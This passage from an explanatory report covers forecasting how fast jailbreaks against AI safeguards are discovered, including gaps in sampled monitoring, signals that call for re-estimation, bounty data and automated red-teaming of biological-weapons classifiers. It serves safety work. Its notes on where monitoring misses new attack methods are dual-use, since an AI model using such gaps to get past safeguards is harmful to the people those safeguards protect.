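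Live tracking can't measure a method until someone has tried it on the model, so the highest value may stay at 0.13 until someone uses a method that works 90% of the time. Jones and colleagues expect live forecasts to be less affected by changes in the queries, but they did not test these forecasts against adaptive attackers. Tracking can also miss a method already in use if the developer checks only a sample of queries. If the developer checks 1% of queries at random, there is only about a 40% chance that the sample will include any of the first 50 uses of a new method.

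Adding the red team's latest queries would cover some methods before attackers use them. The developer should track these queries separately because they come from a different source.

### When to start again

Updating works when new data come from the same situation as the old. Suppose that after the update to 0.73 discoveries per 1,000 hours, searching users make three discoveries in the next 500 hours. The updated distribution gave three or more only a 1.3% chance. Another routine update would raise the mean to 1.5, although the recent rate is 6. A result this surprising is a reason to look for a change that has made the old data a poor guide. These are the most likely changes:

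| Event | How it would show in the data | What to estimate again |
|---|---|---|
| New model or safeguard | Results on a fixed set of test queries jump on the release date | Failure rates for every group |
| Published method | Many accounts send similar queries, and failures rise faster than the number of new methods | The attackers' share of queries and their success rate |
| Change in rewards | Participants and hours change, and finds per month may rise while finds per hour fall | Search effort and the discovery rate |
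| Cheaper automated search | Attempts per account and finds per human hour rise sharply, while finds per query may not | The discovery rate per attempt and per dollar, and the number of attempts |
| New group of users | The mix of languages, tasks or products shifts, and the overall rate moves although each existing group's rate is steady | The query distribution and each group's share of traffic |

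Anthropic's 2025 report has a similar list, which includes changes in the number of potential attackers and signs that a jailbreak is worth more than the bounty. The company committed to investigate and act within 30 days if such a change could seriously weaken the case for its safeguards. Its top bounty reward rose from $26,000 in that report to $45,000 in the February 2026 report, so discovery rates from before and after the increase may come from different participants.

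Automated search may already have made some bounty results out of date. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* reports that by October 2026 the company had built an automated red-teaming system and compared it with bounties on three generations of its biological-weapons classifiers. The comparison used eight questions per generation, and the system beat the best human submission on 23 of the 24 and matched it on the other. It took 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties took weeks to months. A rate of 0.73 discoveries per 1,000 human hours is therefore of little use for predicting how quickly an attacker with a similar tool would find failures, though outsiders may not have one yet.

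The forecast also has to cover at least the time the developer needs to respond. Clymer and colleagues propose that the red team keep searching after release, including for methods on social media and black markets, and that the developer act before the estimated risk passes its limit. Their hypothetical developer needs up to a month to respond, so it forecasts the risk a month ahead. If the limit is 800 failures a day and the number doubles every ten days, a developer that needs 30 days to respond has to start when there are 100 failures a day, because the number will reach 800 by the time it has responded.

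Frequent checks will also produce false alarms. If a developer checks each of the five events every week, and each check has a 5% chance of a false alarm, it should expect about 13 false alarms a year. A stricter threshold would reduce that number but delay the response to real changes. A developer can instead treat the first alarm as a reason to collect more data, and redo the forecast if the new data confirm the change.
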